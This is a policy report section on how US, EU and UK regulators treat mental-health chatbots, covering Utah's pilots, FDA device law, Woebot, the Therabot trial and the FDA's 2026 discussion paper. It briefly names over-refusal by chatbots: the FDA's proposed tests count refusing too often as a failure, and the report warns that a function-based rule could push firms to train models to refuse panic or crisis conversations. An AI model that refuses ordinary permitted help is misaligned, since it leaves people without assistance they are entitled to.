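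Utah's pilots have the most developed checks. Companies file monthly reports, and the office says it verifies the key figures. For pilots like Nolla's, outside auditors review decision logs with the patients' identities removed. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review every case. This is practical for hundreds of prescriptions, each with a named doctor responsible. ChatGPT has too many conversations to review this closely, so a regulator would have to rely on samples.

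Lopopolo's comparison, updated at the end of July 2026, mentions no case of Utah or New York penalising a company under its chatbot law. If there have been none, companies may be complying, or nobody may be looking closely. The cases it does report, in Texas and Pennsylvania, were brought under older consumer protection and medical licensing laws. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test their chatbots' effects on children.

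### Whether reminders and referrals help

Nobody appears to have shown that regular reminders protect people who already know they are talking to a machine. In a February 2026 opinion paper, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that the reminders may not protect them. They also think reminders could worsen distress in isolated people, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Someone who turns to a chatbot because they have nobody else may not benefit from being told every three hours that it isn't human.

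That paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) gives the argument some support. The study looked at teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots and found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress. This undermines the idea that people become attached only because they forget what they are talking to, though it doesn't show that reminders do harm.

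Reminders may help a smaller group, such as children or people with delusions about the chatbot. A survey by Varadarajan and colleagues found that users also value honesty about a chatbot's limits. One clear notice at the start is therefore easier to defend than repeated interruptions. Utah's rule is closer to this than New York's, although under it the heaviest users see the fewest notices. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Campos-Castillo and Laestadius want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them. New York's law doesn't fix the wording, so companies there could help by varying it randomly.

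The evidence for mandatory referrals is not much stronger, since the same survey found no clear link between receiving a referral and contacting a professional. A referral takes little of the user's time and could save a life, so requiring one is reasonable even if few people call. California's annual count will include how many referrals companies made, but not how many users then contacted a crisis service.

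## Medical device approval: why ChatGPT falls outside it

Utah and New York set conditions for chatbots without requiring proof that they help anyone. Medical device law does require proof, but only from companies that offer a product for a medical purpose. A company that sells an app to treat panic disorder needs the FDA's permission. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for general conversation, so ChatGPT can give the same advice without OpenAI running a trial. The European Union and Britain make much the same distinction.

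The FDA does not appear to have authorised any generative chatbot for mental health. Woebot closed its app while seeking authorisation. Therabot did well in a randomised trial, but clinicians and researchers monitored its conversations.

### How the FDA decides what counts as a device

Under federal law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, as the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, explains. The FDA infers this intention mostly from the company's claims in labels, websites and advertisements. It can also consider other evidence, such as what employees say about the product, so a disclaimer doesn't always prevent the FDA from finding that the software is intended for medical use.

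Some health software still escapes device regulation. In 2016 Congress exempted software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA also does not regulate software that only provides general reference material, such as a medical encyclopaedia. Its wellness policy, revised in *General Wellness* (2026), gives similar treatment to other low-risk products that makers offer only for general wellness. The agency has long accepted stress management as a wellness purpose, but not the treatment of an anxiety disorder.

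Suppose four products all tell a user, "Breathe out for longer than you breathe in, and wait for the panic to pass."

| Product | What the maker offers it for | Position under FDA rules |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation app | Managing everyday stress | Free, as a low-risk wellness product |
| Coping-skills app | Reminding people with diagnosed anxiety of techniques that help them | Possibly a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules |
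| Treatment app | Treating panic disorder | Regulated, so the maker needs authorisation |
| ChatGPT | General conversation | Free, because OpenAI claims no medical purpose |

If the user's racing heart were really a heart attack, the advice would be equally dangerous in all four. There is still a reason to regulate products by their purpose. A rule covering every product that can give medical advice would also cover search engines and self-help books, and the FDA could not review them all. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment therefore matters legally as well as warning users.

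### What changed in January 2026

A dispute over a fitness band shows how much discretion the FDA has. In July 2025 the agency warned Whoop, the band's maker, that a feature estimating blood pressure was a medical device even though the company marketed it for wellness. The FDA argued that blood pressure readings are inherently tied to diagnosing high blood pressure, whatever the company claims.

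Six months later, the FDA relaxed its wellness policy. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the policy now covers non-invasive products that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose and similar measurements. Makers must offer the results only for wellness, and the product must not pose a safety risk or replace an authorised device.

On the same day, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support, meaning software that helps people make medical decisions. The commissioner said both documents would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that neither specifically mentions AI. The FDA issued both without asking for public comment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*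 (2026) notes that the decision-support guidance covers only tools for health professionals and sets no policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers used by the public.

Firms that sell chatbots for everyday stress could reasonably conclude that the FDA will leave them alone, but those hoping to treat depression learned nothing new about what evidence they would need.

### Woebot's attempt

Woebot tried to move its product from wellness to treatment. In 2021 the FDA gave its program for postpartum depression "breakthrough" status, which brings a company closer contact with reviewers but doesn't authorise the product. Woebot closed its app in June 2025 without obtaining authorisation.

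Woebot should have been relatively easy to review. According to Cooper and colleagues, it used AI to interpret what users typed, but a simple set of rules chose its replies. Reviewers could in principle have read everything it might say, which is impossible with ChatGPT. Cooper and colleagues also report that most companies that had earlier sought approval for mental health tools without AI, such as video games for people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, went bankrupt during the process or soon after.

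Authorisation takes a company years of work before it earns anything, and patients can meanwhile use a free chatbot that never went through the process. Woebot's failure therefore can't be blamed only on confusion about AI. A faster review would solve only part of the problem, because the authorised product would still have to compete with ChatGPT.

### The Therabot trial

Therabot generates its replies with a language model, as ChatGPT does, but researchers at Dartmouth College trained it on therapeutic conversations. Their trial, published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, enrolled 210 American adults who had significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to four weeks of access to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. People with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis could not take part.

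The table shows the average change in symptoms from the start of the trial, and a larger fall is better. Each condition has its own scale, so the rows cannot be compared.

| Condition | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.13 | −2.63 | −7.93 | −4.22 |
| Generalised anxiety | −2.32 | −0.13 | −3.18 | −1.11 |
| Eating disorder risk | −9.83 | −1.66 | −10.23 | −3.70 |

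After four weeks, people with Therabot had improved by 3.5 points more than those without it on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, a large effect for a treatment of this kind. The gains lasted at least four weeks after the main treatment period, and participants used the app for about six hours on average.

As in the trial among Afghan women, comparing the chatbot with a waiting list probably makes the result look better than a tougher comparison would. The trial also can't show whether Therabot works better than ChatGPT, a workbook or a friendly conversation about something else.

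Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations and intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. That is about one intervention for every four users, even though the trial excluded people at the greatest risk. The trial therefore tested a chatbot under clinical supervision, which is closer to the weekly nurse visits to healers in Nigeria and Ghana than to unsupervised use of ChatGPT.

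### What the FDA has authorised

MedTech Dive reported in August 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them without generative AI. In September it reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

That may be slightly too strong. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps firms get devices cleared, describes one exception. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a product by UpDoc in which a language model talks to the patient, but medical decisions follow a fixed protocol and a clinician supervises. The product does not treat mental illness.

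The FDA has authorised some mental health software. In 2024 it cleared Rejoyn, a prescription depression app that gives set exercises and short lessons to adults already taking an antidepressant. But it does not seem to have authorised a depression chatbot that writes its own replies.

### What the FDA's advisers wanted

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, how it should judge such a chatbot. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) describes the hypothetical cases the panel discussed. In the first, a doctor prescribes a therapy chatbot to an adult with major depression who doesn't want to see a therapist. The FDA then asked about selling the same product without a prescription, letting it diagnose people itself, and offering it to patients aged 21 and under.

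Some panellists saw value in help that people could use before they reached a clinician. John Torous, a psychiatrist, asked whether a chatbot should have to outperform an unrelated chat, a drug or a walk. He wanted regulators to assume the worst outcomes and require proof that each chatbot avoids them. Others wanted clinicians to be able to see how patients were doing and take over.

The panel was much warier of selling the product over the counter. Members asked for randomised trials run independently of the developer. Ray Dorsey, a physician, wanted years of safety data on thousands of people because hundreds of thousands would use the product. Jessica Jackson of Mental Health America, an advocacy group, said the FDA would first have to define therapy, since the over-the-counter version sounded to her more like a wellness app. On children, the chair said, "Our committee is so concerned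 that we don't know what to say."

These are reasonable demands for a new treatment, but OpenAI has never had to meet any of them. The imaginary patient, who is depressed and unwilling to see a therapist, could open ChatGPT today. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations* reports that experts also asked the FDA for a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products.

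### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA then published a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 that suggested rating each generative function on two scales. The first is how directive the function is, from offering information, through telling the user what to do, to acting without supervision. The second is how much harm a wrong answer would cause someone who relied on it. According to Innolitics, the FDA's examples were recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy, which carries little risk, and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital, which carries a great deal.

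A conversation about panic can move a long way across this grid. If a woman wakes with a racing heart and ChatGPT explains what a panic attack is, it has given her information. If it then tells her that she is having one and that it will pass, it has steered her away from the emergency department, which could kill her if the diagnosis is wrong. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether answers become more directive as a conversation goes on, and whether patients are less able than professionals to judge them.

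Adding "talk to your doctor" would also not make an answer less directive in the FDA's view. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* warns companies that the agency might class an output as "action-directing" even if they market the product as informational.

#### Testing before and after release

The FDA drew on how medicine assesses doctors in its approach to testing before release. A company would first run the finished product, not just the underlying model, through a large set of test cases. These could cover how quickly the chatbot recognises an emergency, whether it reassures people too readily, and whether it stays within its role when a user tries to manipulate it emotionally. Refusing too often would also count as a failure.

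The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It might replay real patients' messages, run the product silently alongside ordinary care, or have trained actors play patients, as researchers did to assess village doctors in West Bengal. Only some products would need a full clinical study.

After release, the company might repeat the tests and have clinicians review samples of real conversations. The FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would have suited Woebot, whose costs came before its income, but it would also expose early users to more risk.

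The FDA also proposed letting developers of underlying models voluntarily file information about them. OpenAI, for instance, could confidentially give the agency details of a model's training, known failures and updates, and a small company that built a therapy app on the model could refer to the file in its own application. The file would not authorise the model for any use, and the arrangement would not bring ChatGPT under review. The FDA notes that model developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

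#### What the FDA left open

None of this would apply to a product that isn't a device, and the FDA did not say which generative functions count as devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a threshold issue for many developers. ChatGPT's advice about chest pain might fall in the highest-risk part of the grid and still face no review.

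The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not even draft guidance, and it states that it does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Covington points out that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and that key guidance followed only years later.

### Function or stated purpose

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. For ChatGPT, the main disagreement is whether a product's status should depend on what it does or on what its maker says it is for.

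The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, favours regulating chatbots by what they do. In letters to Congress in April 2026, it asked lawmakers to bar chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions without regulatory review. It also wants to close the loophole that lets a company avoid regulators by saying its product isn't meant for medical use (*AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care*). A later AMA statement on the FDA's plans calls for oversight in proportion to risk. Groups of doctors and hospitals also want technology companies, not clinicians, to be held accountable for the safety of generative AI devices, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

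In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asks the FDA to check each function against the statute, including its exemptions, before rating the risk. It also objects to treating tools for patients as riskier by default, since a tool that gathers questions for the next appointment differs from one that tells a patient to change a dose. That distinction is sound, though the Chamber has an interest in keeping the scope of regulation narrow because its members include companies that make the underlying models. The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries would lead firms to design products to fit the categories rather than to address the danger. That already happens under the intended-use test, as when Earkick renamed its "counselor" a "chatbot for self care".

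The AMA's rule is fairer to users, because a depressed person needs the same protection whatever the company calls its product. But it would be hard to apply to ChatGPT, since the same system writes recipes and explains panic attacks. If discussing panic made it a device, OpenAI might have to seek authorisation for each major update or train the model to refuse such conversations, which is quicker and cheaper. A rule based on function could therefore become a ban on these conversations, and its effect would depend on where people went for help instead.

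The FDA might do better to treat a general chatbot as a device only when it runs a course of treatment or tells a user whether symptoms are an emergency, and not when it offers ordinary comfort or information. OpenAI would still have to recognise when a conversation reaches those points, a problem its safety training already has to solve.

### The European Union and Britain

European law also uses a product's purpose to decide whether it is a medical device. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wooden stick, which is a food accessory in an ice lolly and a medical device when a doctor uses it to hold down a tongue. The paper examines how European rules would treat a chatbot for people recovering from a stroke.

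In their European version of the breathing example, a chatbot that tells the general public that a daily walk improves well-being normally falls outside device law. If a company offers the chatbot to stroke survivors and presents the walk as helping them recover movement, the same advice may count as therapy. Tone and branding matter less. A chatbot called an "AI doctor" may also fall outside device law if it only gives general explanations, though regulators may take notice if its manner suggests medical authority.

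Whether ChatGPT counts as a medical device depends more on what a reply asks the user to do. "Facial drooping may indicate a stroke" is education. If the chatbot assesses a user's own symptoms and tells them to seek emergency care, it may be performing triage, which is a medical purpose. Encouraging people to see a clinician does not have a medical purpose, so a crisis-line referral should not make ChatGPT a device.

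Most software that qualifies as a medical device and gives advice to inform diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa or higher. An outside body must then review the evidence, and the EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems. But Marsfeldt and colleagues place general-purpose chatbots outside device law. Under the AI Act, most chatbots mainly have to tell users that they are AI.

The European system has certified at least one advanced medical chatbot. Prof. Valmed, which supports decisions about diagnosis and treatment, reached class IIb by retrieving its answers from a controlled library of documents. Marsfeldt and colleagues know of no purely generative model that has been certified. They also cite a review of 1,055 customised health chatbots from September 2024. None had approval from European, American or Australian regulators, although 59% took on the role of a medical expert.

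European regulators judge a chatbot by its overall purpose, so an occasional reply that sounds like a doctor's does not change how they classify it. But they may reassess a chatbot whose behaviour repeatedly contradicts its stated purpose, which could eventually matter for ChatGPT. OpenAI has published figures on how often users discuss suicide, so it could hardly claim not to expect these conversations. It is harder to say whether they amount to medical use, because listening to someone and urging them to get help is not treatment.

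Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency took a similar position in 2023, writing that a language model offered for general purposes, with no medical claims, is unlikely to be a device, while one adapted for medical use probably is. Under its February 2025 guidance on digital mental health tools, regulation depends on how much the software does as well as its purpose, so a digital leaflet about anxiety can be exempt while a program that tailors treatment is not. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. None of these steps brings an ordinary ChatGPT conversation under device law.

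### Whether certifying a few products helps

If most people keep using uncertified chatbots, a certified one can only slightly raise the share of people who get adequate help. Suppose 1,000 people ask chatbots for help, and a general chatbot helps 50% of them adequately while a certified one would help 70%. These figures are assumptions, as in the Malawi calculation. If 50 people switch, ten more get adequate help. Improving the general chatbot by one percentage point would help about as many, and 250 people would have to switch to match a five-point improvement.

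Clinic closures in Kenya did little for the average patient for the same reason.

More people might use certified products if doctors prescribed them and insurers paid for them. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, has paid clinicians since 2025 for supplying some authorised mental health apps. A certified chatbot would also give researchers something to compare ChatGPT with, and FDA approval would give patients a good reason to trust it. Illinois's ban on AI therapy would still apply to a certified chatbot.

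The larger difficulty is who would be allowed to use a tested chatbot. Dartmouth's trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, and some of the FDA's advisers would limit an over-the-counter chatbot to people with mild depression. These precautions are sensible for a single product, but they would keep the tested chatbot from many of the people at highest risk and leave them with ChatGPT. General chatbots have few such restrictions, and many people with suicidal thoughts already confide in them.
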